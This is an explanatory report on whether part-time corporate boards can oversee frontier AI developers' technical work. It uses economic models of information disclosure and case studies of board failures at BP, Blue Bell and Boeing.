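# Can boards without operational contact oversee AI developers' technical work?

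## What is a board's job, and what counts as contact with operations?

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and is legally responsible for supervising the company. The chief executive and the senior staff who run the company day to day are its management. Nearly every large company has this arrangement. It is under unusual strain at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because many of their most important decisions are technical and most of the people legally answerable for those decisions have other jobs or are retired.

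The law leaves much about boards open. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, a board may have a single member, and it must either manage the company's business or direct those who do. Boards of large companies direct the executives who manage the business. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, directors owe the company and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care. Some countries split the work between a supervisory board of outsiders and a management board of executives. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023), standards from an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, covers both single-board and two-board systems.

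### Who sits on a board, and for how many hours

The fullest counts of directors cover the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American listed companies. Spencer Stuart (2025), an executive-search firm, found that these boards average 10.7 directors. Of these, 9.2 are independent, which means roughly that they have no job at the company and no close tie to it or its managers. "Outside director" is a broader term for a board member whom the company does not employ and who usually serves part-time. Smaller listed companies have similar boards. Most boards have eight to twelve directors, according to *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Jones, 2025).

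Directors tend to be veterans of general management and finance. In Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026), 37% of new independent directors were current or former chief executives and another 27% came from finance. The average sitting independent director was nearly 64. A year earlier, technology and telecommunications was the most common industry background among new directors, at 16%, but a career in telecommunications doesn't prepare someone to read a machine-learning experiment. The mix also changes slowly. *S&P 500 Board Composition* (Morrison, 2026) reports 364 new independent directors across the whole index, the fewest since 2016.

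The full board meets about seven times a year on average, with a median of six. Sikora (2025), in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, estimates that an independent director spends more than 300 hours a year on board work, up from under 250 a decade before. In a survey by Spencer Stuart (2024), directors of public companies reported 242 hours and directors of private ones 148, including travel and preparation. In 40-hour weeks, that is six to seven and a half weeks a year at a public company and less than four at a private one, as some frontier AI developers are.

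Much of the time in the room goes to listening. Several directors in the 2024 survey complained that management presentations eat up the meeting, and one wrote that the meatiest issues come up in executive session, the part that directors usually hold without management, which gets a minor slot on the agenda. (Still, 74% of those surveyed thought they had enough meeting time.)

Boards get through more work by delegating to committees. The New York Stock Exchange requires three, covering audit, pay, and nominations and governance, and the average S&P 500 board has 4.1. Audit committees meet about eight times a year. Only 18% of S&P 500 boards have a science and technology committee, and even among information-technology companies only 20% do. Delaware law allows a committee, which may consist of one director, to exercise most of the board's powers. Under the OECD standard, the whole board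 normally remains responsible for what its committees do. A safety committee, such as OpenAI's, therefore gives a few directors more time with the subject but doesn't relieve the other directors of responsibility for it.

### Proposing and approving

What separates this work from management's? The classic answer comes from two economists. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, broke every decision into four steps:

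- initiation, in which someone proposes a course of action;
- ratification, in which someone chooses which proposals go ahead;
- implementation, in which someone carries them out;
- monitoring, in which someone measures how well the people responsible did and rewards them accordingly.

In "Separation of Ownership and Control" (1983), Fama and Jensen call initiating and implementing decisions "decision management", and ratifying and monitoring them "decision control". The managers of a large company do not own most of it, so they do not bear most of the gains and losses from their decisions. If the same person could propose, approve, run and evaluate a project, the owners would have little protection. Organisations that survive, they argue, separate decision management from decision control. The board is at the top of the control side. It hires, fires and pays the top managers, and it ratifies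 and monitors the important decisions.

A board cannot approve and monitor every decision itself. At an AI developer, a research group might propose a training run, a vice-president approve the computing budget, engineers carry out the run and a testing team measure the result, all between two board meetings. Fama and Jensen explain this kind of delegation by what they call specific information, meaning detailed knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another. When such knowledge is spread through an organisation, the authority to approve and monitor has to be spread among the people who know enough to use it. Large organisations are usually more complex in this sense than small ones, but Fama and Jensen allowed for exceptions. A mutual fund can be simple even when it holds a great deal of money, while a research university is complex even when it is small, because its knowledge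 is spread over faculty and administrators. An AI developer is much more like the university, so its board mostly oversees the monitoring that other people do.

The same idea explains why information asymmetry, where management knows things about the company that the board does not, can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. Even an honest engineer who has watched a model misbehave for three weeks cannot fit what she knows into a dozen slides. Managers can also withhold information on purpose, and economists have modelled when they will, but the asymmetry would exist even if they never did, because knowledge like the engineer's is hard to pass on.

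A later critique, *Owners vs executives and decisions vs control*, argues that boards themselves decide a company's main goals, that nobody can "control" a decision, only its execution and results, and that Fama and Jensen's 1983 terms are undefined. The last objection seems wrong, since Fama and Jensen briefly define each of the four steps. The first has some merit, because a board that decides to turn a research laboratory into a product company has done more than ratify a proposal. But the four steps fit the narrower task of supervising technical work well enough, and the critique offers no new data against them.

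### Four channels to the work

Operational contact means a board's own access to the work through four channels: presence, direct conversation with staff, and both records and checks that management does not filter. A board can have any one of these without the others, and each has an imitation that looks much like it on a meeting agenda.

The most literal form of contact with operations is presence, such as when a director sits in on a release review or watches a team try to break a model's safeguards. Attending board meetings doesn't count, because a director could attend every meeting in person for ten years and never see the work. Delaware law treats a director who joins a meeting by telephone as present in person, which is sensible for establishing a quorum, but that is a different kind of presence. A guided tour with prepared demonstrations offers little more contact than a board meeting.

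Direct talk means a director can question the people who ran the test without their manager choosing who speaks. Fama and Jensen expected boards to seek information from lower-level managers about those at the top. They also saw the danger to the person who talks, and expected companies to need the board's consent to fire top managers. A junior safety researcher does not have that protection. For staff, the OECD proposes that the audit committee or an ethics committee provide a confidential contact point for reporting unethical or illegal conduct.

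Records such as test results, incident logs and written objections to a decision count as operational contact when directors receive them as staff made them at the time. A quarterly summary of the same material is management's account of it. The summary may be fair and, for most purposes, more useful, but a director who has never read the records behind one can't judge whether it is.

Finally, a board can use checks by people who do not answer only to management. Internal audit is a team within the company that checks its controls and reports to the board as well as to management. External evaluators test a developer's models or check its safeguards. The OECD's principles acknowledge that non-executive directors lack the access that key managers have, and recommend putting them in touch with the internal auditor and the head of risk and letting them take outside advice at the company's expense.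 A checker's independence depends on who hires, pays and can dismiss them. If the chief executive controls all three, the checker is less independent than a reporting line to the board suggests.

A board doesn't have to do any of this. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. The OECD goes somewhat further and considers it good practice for directors to satisfy themselves that the company's key information systems are fundamentally sound.

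Directors also need the technical competence to interpret the information these channels bring them. A director without the background could spend a day watching capability tests and learn little from them, while a professor of machine learning who sees only management's summary has the expertise but too little information to apply it to. Boards may also overrate their expertise. In a survey that Spencer Stuart cites, 63% of directors thought their board had the specific expertise its company needed, compared with 43% of chief executives. The firm also suggests that, for a company facing disruption from AI, a director who has led a digital transformation may be more useful than an AI specialist. That advice is plausible for a retailer but applies poorly to a company whose product is the model.

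### What effective oversight requires

In the rest of this report, oversight means that a board learns of a problem in time, understands it, and can make management act. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten days, and its testers find that a known type of attack gets past the safeguards in 3% of attempts.

The board may not learn of the finding in time. It goes into the papers for the next regular meeting, five weeks away, and by then the model has been public for almost a month. The directors would have understood the finding and stopped the release if they had seen it earlier.

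Directors may also get information promptly but not understand it. Suppose a board paper reports that safeguards held in 97% of attempts. The directors may think this is a good result if none of them asks how many times an attacker can try. If attempts are independent, someone who tries a hundred times has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.97^100).

In the third case, the directors know about the test result, understand it and ask for a delay, but management declines. The company's rules leave release decisions to the chief executive. The board can still dismiss her, but it has no successor ready and will not do so over one test result. The release goes ahead on schedule.

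More contact with the work would help in the first case, and might help in the second if a tester were there to explain the number. It would not help in the third, where the board has no power short of dismissal.

Technical work here means the training, testing, safeguarding, internal use and release of AI models. A director would need to see different things for each.

| Technical work | What it involves | What a director would need to see |
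|---|---|---|
| Training runs | The weeks or months of computation that produce a model | The purpose and scale of the run before it starts, the findings that would halt it, and a log of what went wrong on the way |
| Capability tests | Trials of what the model can do, including dangerous tasks | Every result, abandoned tests included; how long the testers had and how hard they pushed; the danger threshold, and proof that it predates the results |
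| Safeguards | Training the model to refuse, filters, monitoring, and security against theft | What happened when skilled people tried to break them, and which known holes remain open |
| Internal use | Work that the model does inside the company, often before any release | Which systems the model can reach, who can shut it off, and every incident so far |
| Release | Giving customers or the public access | The recommendation with any dissent attached, and whatever evidence came in after management wrote it |

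A director can understand most of this without reading code, given someone competent to ask. Internal use is probably the easiest part to overlook. A release has a date, which tends to prompt a board paper, but staff may start using a model internally without the board receiving one.

### Is distance a strength or a weakness?

Some people hold that a board can do its job because it is separate from management. They argue that a director who spends her weeks with the research team will come to share its deadlines and friendships, and will end up judging decisions she helped to make. The OECD's principles call for objective judgement and treat independence from management as its first condition. In Fama and Jensen's account, outside directors settle disputes among managers, set executive pay and look for new top executives, tasks that should not be left to the managers themselves. Sikora warns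 that if directors' hours rise much further, people will start to question their independence.

The opposing view is that distance mainly keeps directors ignorant, and that their judgement is not really independent if it rests on management's information. Parts of Fama and Jensen's argument also support this view. They thought it natural for the most influential board members to be insiders, because insiders have specific information about the organization, and they expected several top managers to sit on the board so that it could hear from each about the others. American boards have gone the other way. Spencer Stuart found that the chief executive is the only non-independent director on 65% of S&P 500 boards, which means the only member who knows the work from inside is the person the others are there to supervise.

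Both views can be right about the same board. They disagree about the remedy, since one side would give the directors better briefing papers and the other would send them to the laboratory. Much depends on what erodes independence. If the cause is closeness to the managers, a director could read incident logs and question testers with little effect on her judgement. If closeness to the work is enough, because anyone who follows a project for long begins to want it to succeed, then a board loses some of its detachment as it learns about the work.

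## Why does information fail to reach directors?

Wherever directors sit, they learn most of what they know about the work from managers, who have a stake in how the board reacts. Economists have modelled how information gets lost as a result, and in most of their models nobody lies. The loss occurs at a different point in each model, which matters to anyone choosing between sending directors into the laboratory and putting scientists on the board.

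One example illustrates most of the reasons information fails to reach directors. A frontier AI developer has tested a model's safeguards and scored them on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The directors want to know the score, but the manager who reports to the board wants them to think well of the model.

### Results that never arrive

If the manager can withhold the score but can't falsify it, perhaps because the directors could ask for the test records, then under certain conditions she will show it even when it is bad. Milgrom (1981) proved this in *Good News and Bad News* and credited the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. Milgrom's example was a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misstate them, facing a buyer who can tell when something is missing.

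The directors know that a score exists, and before hearing it they think every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the manager stayed silent whatever the score, they would guess the average, 0.5. Any manager with a score above 0.5 would then do better to reveal it. Once the directors realise this, they take silence to mean a score below 0.5 and guess 0.25, so any manager with a score above 0.25 also does better to reveal it. Each repetition of this reasoning halves the guess, until the directors take silence to mean a score of zero and only a manager with that score has no reason to reveal it.

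Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as one of extreme skepticism, which few boards seem likely to sustain. A director who assumed the worst about every missing number would soon exhaust her colleagues' patience. The proof also assumes that the buyer can check the seller's claim "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom acknowledges that this assumption is extreme and suggests studying cases where the buyer doesn't know how many facts the seller has.

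The best-known model of that kind comes from Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Dye sought to explain why managers withhold information such as annual earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the earnings. In his model, investors don't know whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with none.

The safeguard score shows how far this goes (the numbers are illustrative and are not Dye's). Let *p* be the probability that a score exists at all. The test may have slipped by a month or crashed halfway through, and a manager without a score cannot prove that she lacks one. She shows any score above some cut-off *x* and withholds the rest. Directors who hear nothing have two explanations to weigh:

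- With probability 1 − p there is no score, and their best guess about the safeguards stays at 0.5.
- With probability p·x there is a score below the cut-off, and such scores average x/2.

Their guess on hearing nothing is the weighted average of the two:

[(1 − p)/2 + p·x²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·x]

The cut-off settles where a manager holding exactly *x* gains nothing by speaking or by keeping quiet, which means where this guess equals *x*. Multiplying out gives

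p·x²/2 + (1 − p)·x − (1 − p)/2 = 0

and the solution between 0 and 1 is x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Probability that a score exists (p) | Manager withholds scores below (x) | Chance that the board hears nothing | Share of those silences that hide a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 22% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | none |

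The directors in this example are not fooled on average, because they know that silence sometimes hides bad news and mark the model down for it. But when *p* is 0.8, they mark it down to 0.31 whether the hidden score is 0.3 or 0.02, and a board safety committee exists to hear about scores like 0.02. Even when the directors are 99% sure that a score exists, the worst 9% of scores stay hidden.

Operational contact raises the board's *p*. A director who has seen the test schedule, or has talked to the engineer who ran the test, knows that there is a score. For that test *p* is 1, and the manager might as well show the result. The director doesn't have to see or understand the score for this to work, so it is about the easiest benefit to get from contact. A dated list of every test that staff have completed would provide much of the same benefit.

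The contact also doesn't have to be constant. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors only sometimes find out whether a firm has information, and the manager's cut-off falls steadily as their chance of finding out rises. The cut-off for the safeguard score behaves similarly. When *p* is 0.5, giving the board an even chance of discovering whether a score exists lowers the cut-off from 0.41 to about 0.28. This assumes the manager can't tell beforehand whether the board knows, which is an argument for unannounced visits.

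Even directors who know that a result exists may not learn what it is if telling them is costly, for instance because a written paper could surface in a lawsuit. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models managers who everyone knows have news, and finds that they still disclose only sufficiently good news when disclosure is costly. The paper also finds that public information can increase voluntary disclosure. However, an outside source of news is of limited help if nobody is sure how accurate it is. In Guttman and Kremer's (2024) model, a manager who must decide what to disclose before seeing such news still never discloses the worst values. Both models concern firms and investors, so they apply only loosely to boardrooms.

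### Reports too vague to act on

Much of what a board hears can't be checked. For example, "The safeguards are holding up well" is an opinion that no test record would prove false. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much a listener can learn from such claims when the speaker knows more and wants something slightly different.

The bias is the gap between what the two sides want. With a bias of 0.1, a manager who knows the score is 0.5 would like the board to act as though it were 0.6. She may sincerely believe this is best, perhaps because she thinks the directors are a little too nervous.

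She can't simply report 0.5 and expect them to believe her. If the directors took her at her word, she would say 0.6. They would learn to subtract 0.1, so she would say 0.7, and before long her exact figures would mean nothing. A coarser statement can hold up, though. Sobel and Crawford showed that the speaker ends up reporting, in effect, only which range the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof and repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

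With a bias of 0.1 the manager has two credible messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Directors who hear "below 0.3" guess 0.15, the middle of that range. On "above 0.3" they guess 0.65. Now check what she would want to say:

- If the score is 0.2, she wants the board to think 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she admits to the low score.
- If the score is 0.3, she wants the board to think 0.4, which is exactly halfway between the two guesses, and she doesn't mind which message she sends.
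- If the score is 0.35, she wants the board to think 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so she says "above 0.3".

The manager does best by telling the truth whatever her score, so the directors can believe her. This would not hold if the dividing line were at 0.5. The directors would then guess 0.25 if she claimed to be below the line and 0.75 if she claimed to be above it. A manager with a score of 0.45 who wants them to think it is 0.55 would do better by falsely claiming to be above the line, because 0.75 is closer to 0.55 than 0.25 is.

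For a bias of *b*, the line falls at ½ − 2b. It reaches zero when *b* is 0.25, and at that bias or above, the board should believe nothing the manager says about the score. Dean (2017) shows in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, that a manager can send *n* different credible messages only while 2b·n·(n − 1) is less than 1. She can therefore send three only if the bias is below about 0.083, and even with a bias of 0.01 she can send only seven. The exact figures depend on assuming that all scores are equally likely and that each side's loss from an error is proportional to the error's square.

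In the two-message case, the good news is much vaguer than the bad, since "above 0.3" covers scores of both 0.31 and 0.95. A director who has heard for a year that testing was "broadly satisfactory" may have been told nothing false, but she still can't tell a model that barely passed from one that did very well. She won't hear about problems that fall within the satisfactory range.

The bias also tends to be largest where a board has most reason to ask questions. Executives who hold stock and want to ship a product may want very different things from directors who think they answer to the public for its safety. In this model, the more their interests differ, the less the directors can learn from what the executives tell them. Even coarse messages may not get through, because, as Dean points out, "babbling" is always a possible outcome, in which the speaker's words carry no information, the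 listener ignores them, and neither can do better by changing only their own behavior.

A board can address this problem without anyone's aims changing if it has access to the test records. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most earlier theory into two families of models. In those like Milgrom's, a speaker can withhold facts but can't lie about them, while in those that follow Crawford and Sobel, the speaker can also lie. Directors who can open the test records whenever they like move from the second situation to the first, because they can check the manager's "0.5". She can then give an exact figure and be believed, though she can still try to hide the test itself.

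### Telling a strict board less

These models take the board as given. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, working paper 2005, published 2007) examines how a chief executive's openness depends on the kind of board he faces.

In this model, the board monitors the chief executive, which means it can overrule his choice of project, and it also advises him. He dislikes monitoring because he values control and because his favourite projects are not always the ones that suit shareholders. He likes advice because it raises the value of the firm and leaves the choice with him. Directors do both jobs better when they know more, but they depend on him for knowledge of the firm.

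In Adams and Ferreira's model, shareholders first elect a board with some degree of independence. When a non-routine decision comes up, there is some probability that only the chief executive has the relevant facts about the firm, in which case he decides whether to share them. Otherwise the board has them too. The board then decides how hard to monitor and gathers some information of its own. If its monitoring succeeds, it imposes the project it prefers. If not, the chief executive picks the project, and the board can only advise. Independent boards monitor harder because Adams and Ferreira assume that monitoring is less burdensome for them than for insiders, whose careers depend on the chief executive.

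The chief executive will therefore not share what he knows with a board that is too independent. An example with invented numbers, much simpler than the paper's model, shows why. Suppose control is worth 10 to him, and well-informed advice adds 2 if he keeps control. A friendly board takes the decision away from him 10% of the time if he stays silent and 20% of the time if he shares what he knows. Silence is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to him and sharing is worth 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, so he shares. A strict board takes the decision away 30% of the time if he stays silent and 60% of the time if he shares. Silence is then worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and sharing only 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, so he stays silent. The strict board still takes the decision more often than the friendly one (30% against 20%), but it does so without his information.

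Losing control can harm a chief executive even if he keeps his job. Adams and Ferreira cite a 2002 magazine article in which Joseph Bower wrote that formally overruling a chief executive is nearly the same as firing him. Bower said Coca-Cola's board had overruled Douglas Daft, who stayed on as a much less powerful chief executive.

The result would not hold under several conditions, most obviously if the board learned the facts some other way, because the chief executive would then gain nothing by withholding them. Adams and Ferreira allow for the board learning them by chance, and operational contact would be a deliberate way to make that happen.

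The trade-off also depends on the same directors both advising and monitoring the CEO. Where a country's law splits the board in two, the CEO can consult his advisers without giving information to his monitors, and Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee within a single board may perform some of a supervisory board's functions. Separating the roles protects the advice, but it's less clear that it helps the monitors, who still have to get their information from somewhere. A safety committee set up only to monitor could have the same problem.

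A contract that punished the chief executive for staying silent would also work. Adams and Ferreira assume such contracts are unavailable, because part-time directors may not know what to ask for and the chief executive may often have nothing to tell them. Uncertainty about whether the manager has anything to tell also protects him in Dye's model, and contact with the work would reduce that uncertainty for directors here.

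A sceptic could also question the model's assumption that insiders monitor no better than outsiders. If insiders' greater knowledge of the business made them better monitors, the best board in this model would consist of insiders. Adams and Ferreira set this possibility aside because it contradicts what most advocates of governance reform believe, which is a fairly weak reason.

"A Theory of Friendly Boards" concludes that shareholders can be better off with a friendly board. That advice doesn't transfer well to AI developers, because it is based on shareholder value, and much of the harm from a badly safeguarded model would fall on people who own no shares. But the paper's warning that a board may know less after a reform that only makes it tougher does apply to AI developers. The paper's model is theoretical, so estimating how much less would require data.

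### More than directors can take in

Even a manager with nothing to hide has to choose what to present in a two-hour meeting. Milgrom also considered this problem, using the case of a buyer who can absorb only some of the salesman's facts. The salesman can then show the most favourable ones, and the buyer, who expects this, assumes that any fact left out is no better than the worst one shown.

The worst test result may matter more to a board than the average. A manager with twenty test scores and room to report five shows the board the best five. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest of those five will typically be about 0.76, and the lowest of all twenty about 0.05. A wary director can infer that the other fifteen scores are below the five she sees, but she can't tell that one of them is 0.05. The director would learn more about the danger by asking for the five lowest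 scores.

In *Are Boards Designed to Fail?*, Boivie, Bednar, Aguilera and colleagues (2016) make the best-known case against expecting much from boards, based on limits of this sort. They treat a board as a group of people who must obtain, process and share information, rather than focusing on incentives and ability, the usual explanations for weak monitoring. They reviewed almost 300 research articles from fields including finance, psychology and sociology, according to their summary in FM magazine, *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight*. They identified ten barriers, some involving the individual director and others the board or the firm. IEDP's *Barriers to Corporate Governance*, an account of the research for executives, mentions board size and company complexity among them.

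Lack of time would make it hard for an AI developer's outside directors to follow its technical work. A testing team of ten people working 40-hour weeks puts in 400 hours a week, more than an outside director typically gives to the whole company in a year. Directors also have difficulty sharing what they learn. One director may have the background to understand an incident log, but only ten minutes at the end of a meeting to explain it to nine others who lack that background.

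The review's case is weaker than its title suggests. It lists barriers but doesn't measure how often they prevent effective oversight. Boivie and colleagues themselves describe demands that vary by director, board and firm, which implies that some boards are better placed than others. IEDP's account presents the barriers as ones that companies can address. A year before the review appeared, Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) described scholars in half a dozen disciplines, and many consultants, proposing ways to make boards better monitors. That effort suggests that many people think the problem can be solved, though it may also suggest that nobody has solved it.

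A better reply is that oversight doesn't require a director to follow daily operations. An economist's blog post about the review, Conversable Economist's *Corporate Boards Stop Expecting the Impossible* (2016), asked whether it was implausible to expect boards to monitor the daily operations of large companies, and it probably is. A director instead needs the few results that ought to change a decision, and someone has to pick them out for her. If management picks them, she has the same problem as with the manager who shows the best five scores.

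### Bad faith and expertise

Ruth Aguilera, who co-wrote the review, said in Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?* that she and her colleagues don't believe boards are "naturally lazy, wicked or incompetent". Managers also deserve some benefit of the doubt, depending on how the information failed to reach directors.

Withholding a known result comes closest to bad faith, and former OpenAI directors say it happened to them. A manager who does it may still tell herself that the test was preliminary and would only confuse people. A chief executive who goes quiet in front of a strict board is also choosing to keep directors ignorant, though he might call it protecting the company from clumsy interference. Vague reporting requires much less bad faith. A sincere disagreement about acceptable risk is enough to cause it if directors can't tell an honest manager from one who shades the truth.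 This hurts the honest manager, because her exact figure sounds just like an inflated one. Information can also fail to reach directors through no one's fault, when the board has more material than it can absorb.

More technical expertise on the board would help most with information overload. An expert reads a test log faster, knows which lines to skip and can ask for the results that matter. She would also help somewhat with withheld results, because she knows which tests a competent laboratory runs before a release and would notice if one were missing. But general knowledge can't tell her whether a particular laboratory has finished a particular test, so the manager can still withhold results without her knowing.

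Directors' technical expertise does little to make managers' reports less vague. Managers shade their reports because their aims differ from the board's, and a director's expertise doesn't change that. An expert director can insist on a number instead of a vague description, but she needs the records or an independent check before she can rely on it.

A director's technical expertise could make a guarded chief executive either more or less open with her. She can give him better advice, so he has more to gain from talking to her. But she can also do more with what he tells her, including overrule him. If he cares a great deal about control, appointing her might make him more careful about what he says.

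## How did boards remote from operations fail in other industries?

Investigators and courts have reconstructed what directors knew before several industrial disasters, in some cases meeting by meeting. The records are especially detailed for BP, the ice cream maker Blue Bell and Boeing. At all three, employees had evidence of danger well before people died. BP's directors received regular safety reports, but these combined the figures for individual refineries. Blue Bell's directors heard only favourable news about their plants, and Boeing's received no regular reports on aircraft safety.

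### BP: safety figures that hid the danger

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The refinery had had two fatal accidents the year before. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel. BP set one up under James Baker, a former U.S. secretary of state, and it examined all five of the company's American refineries.

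Every year from 1999 to 2005, BP's management gave a board committee a report on health, safety and the environment, which listed risks at various levels of the company and what managers planned to do about them. But *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) found material deficiencies at all five of BP's U.S. refineries. It also found a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's systems for preventing major accidents worked and how well the company thought they worked.

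Some of the information was lost because managers combined the refineries' figures as they passed them up, which can hide a problem even when every manager reports honestly. By the time the figures reached the head of the refining and marketing business, nobody presented them separately for each refinery. Suppose that four refineries have 2% of their safety inspections overdue and a fifth has 20% (these numbers are invented). If all five do the same number of inspections, the average is 5.6%, and the board would see the same figure if every refinery were at 5.6%.

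BP also judged the safety of its refineries mainly by injury rates, which mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Explosions have other causes, such as corroded pipes, failed alarms and skipped maintenance, and preventing them is a separate field called process safety. BP took the considerable improvement in its injury rates as a sign that it had process safety under control. Baker and colleagues note that other companies made the same mistake. BP collected some data on process safety but apparently did not understand or accept what they indicated.

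Major explosions are too rare to have given the board a better measure. A plant with a 1-in-20 chance of a major explosion each year has about a 60% chance of going ten years without one (0.95^10). A plant with a tenth of that annual risk has about a 95% chance. A director who knows only that a plant has gone ten years without a major explosion can't tell with any confidence which kind it is. An AI developer's board would have the same difficulty if it judged safeguards by the absence of a catastrophe.

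Better access to BP's records would have helped its directors only up to a point. At three of the five refineries, including Texas City, the panel found no open and trusting communication between managers and workers. It also thought BP's system probably led to underreporting of accidents and near misses. BP's safety audits relied heavily on its own auditors, focused on whether the legally required systems existed, and repeatedly found some of the same faults.

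BP had instructed the panel not to assign blame for the accident. Within that limit, Baker and colleagues held executives and refining managers responsible for putting a working safety system in place, and criticised the board for not ensuring that they did. The panel could not say whether the executives had missed the warning signs or had seen them and failed to respond effectively. Foley (2007) put the criticism more strongly in *Browne leadership lambasted over Texas safety lapses*, writing that the panel had condemned the chief executive, Lord Browne, for a failure of leadership.

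The panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor to report to it on progress every year for at least five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board wanted BP to add a director with expertise in process safety.

The panel's own work is some evidence that outsiders can learn about a refinery. Its eleven members came from outside BP, and several were experts, including an MIT professor of system safety and a trade union official who monitored refineries. In little more than a year they found problems that years of annual reports had not made clear to BP's directors. They used all four channels of operational contact by visiting the refineries, interviewing workers and managers, surveying the workforce, reviewing documents and sending in technical consultants. They also had two advantages that a board usually lacks. After 15 deaths everyone knew there were problems to find, and the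 panel didn't have to supervise the rest of an oil company at the same time.

### Blue Bell: good news only

In 2015, Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria led to the deaths of three people in Kansas. The company recalled all its products, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder sued the directors, and the case reached Delaware's Supreme Court. The court's opinion, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), sets out the shareholder's account. The court was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, so it took his specific allegations as true and drew reasonable inferences in his favour. No trial had tested those allegations, or the ones in the Boeing ruling discussed below.

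According to the complaint, managers had plenty of warning. From 2009, federal and state inspectors cited Blue Bell's plants for faults such as condensation dripping into cartons waiting to be filled. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013. On January 20 and 24, 2014, an outside laboratory reported more positive results from the Oklahoma plant. The board met on January 29, and its minutes do not mention these results.

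Ten tests came back positive in 2014. That April, the head of operations told the board about "a good report" from a Texas environmental regulator. In September he told it that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The September remark was the board's only recorded discussion of food safety until the first recall, in February 2015.

The managers appear to have chosen which facts to show the directors, like the salesman in Milgrom's model, but the directors, unlike the buyers in that model, did not treat silence as bad news. A large ice cream company is bound to test for bacteria, so the directors could have asked for the latest results without knowing any microbiology.

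Blue Bell's board included people who had run the company, so its failure is hard to blame on distance from operations. Paul Kruse, the chief executive, whose family had run the company for most of a century, also chaired the board from 2014. Another director had been chief financial officer until that year. In the suit, the lower court found reason to doubt whether seven of the eleven directors could judge the Kruse family impartially, and the Supreme Court added an eighth. Fama and Jensen expected insiders to bring their knowledge of the company to the board, but if the allegations are true, the insider who knew most about the contamination chaired the meetings and did not raise it.

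The directors deferred to management and were slow to act even after they learned of the problem, and better test reports would not have fixed that. They met on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas health officials had notified the company of positive tests, but the minutes again contain nothing about listeria. They learned of it on 25 February, two days after a limited recall had begun, left the response to management, and a month later passed a resolution supporting the chief executive. In February 2016 the board voted to remove Kruse as chairman. When he threatened to resign as chief executive, all but two directors voted to reinstate him.

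### Boeing: one man's account of a crash

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019. In both crashes, a program called MCAS forced the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS to correct the aircraft's tendency to pitch upwards, but MCAS relied on a single sensor that was prone to false readings.

In 2013 Boeing's engineers proposed a feature to detect false readings, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In 2015 one engineer asked whether the aircraft was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), a ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery, describes how Boeing handled such concerns internally. Staff sent safety reports to a Safety Review Board, but middle managers dealt with them and it had no link to the board of directors. In the summer of 2018 a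 senior manager at the 737 factory warned the head of the programme about safety, and retired soon afterwards. Some complaints like his reached senior executives, but none reached a director.

When Boeing's directors approved the 737 MAX in 2011, nobody asked whether fitting larger engines to an old design raised safety questions, according to three people who were in the room. The directors then gave the chief executive authority over the rest of the project. None of the board's five committees had aircraft safety in its charter. Boeing had also deliberately put some distance between its leaders and its engineers. It moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago in 2001, in the words of a source that Zurn quotes, "to escape the influence of the resident flight engineers".

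But the directors did receive some kinds of information despite their distance from operations. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, sent them a business summary every month. In February 2019 they could read that Boeing was on track to deliver 206 aircraft that quarter, 147 of them 737s. A board in another city can follow a factory closely when someone decides that it should, as happened at Boeing for production and finance.

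Muilenburg did not contact the directors until a week after the first crash. In a half-page email, he assured them that the aircraft was safe but did not mention MCAS. On 12 November, The Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about the system from airlines and pilots. When a director forwarded a news summary, Muilenburg told the board that the article was false and blamed the crew. The board first convened on 23 November, for an optional telephone update. Management's notes for the call did explain MCAS and a planned software fix.

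From then on, the board no longer lacked information. The directors knew about the crash and the press reports, and any who joined the call would have heard about the software if management followed its notes. At the December meeting, they allotted five minutes to a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters, though the crash was also on the list for their executive session. On 25 February, they put off any investigation of their own until regulators had finished, or until they thought one appropriate. The second crash came thirteen days later, and they did not consider grounding the aircraft until the American regulator had grounded it.

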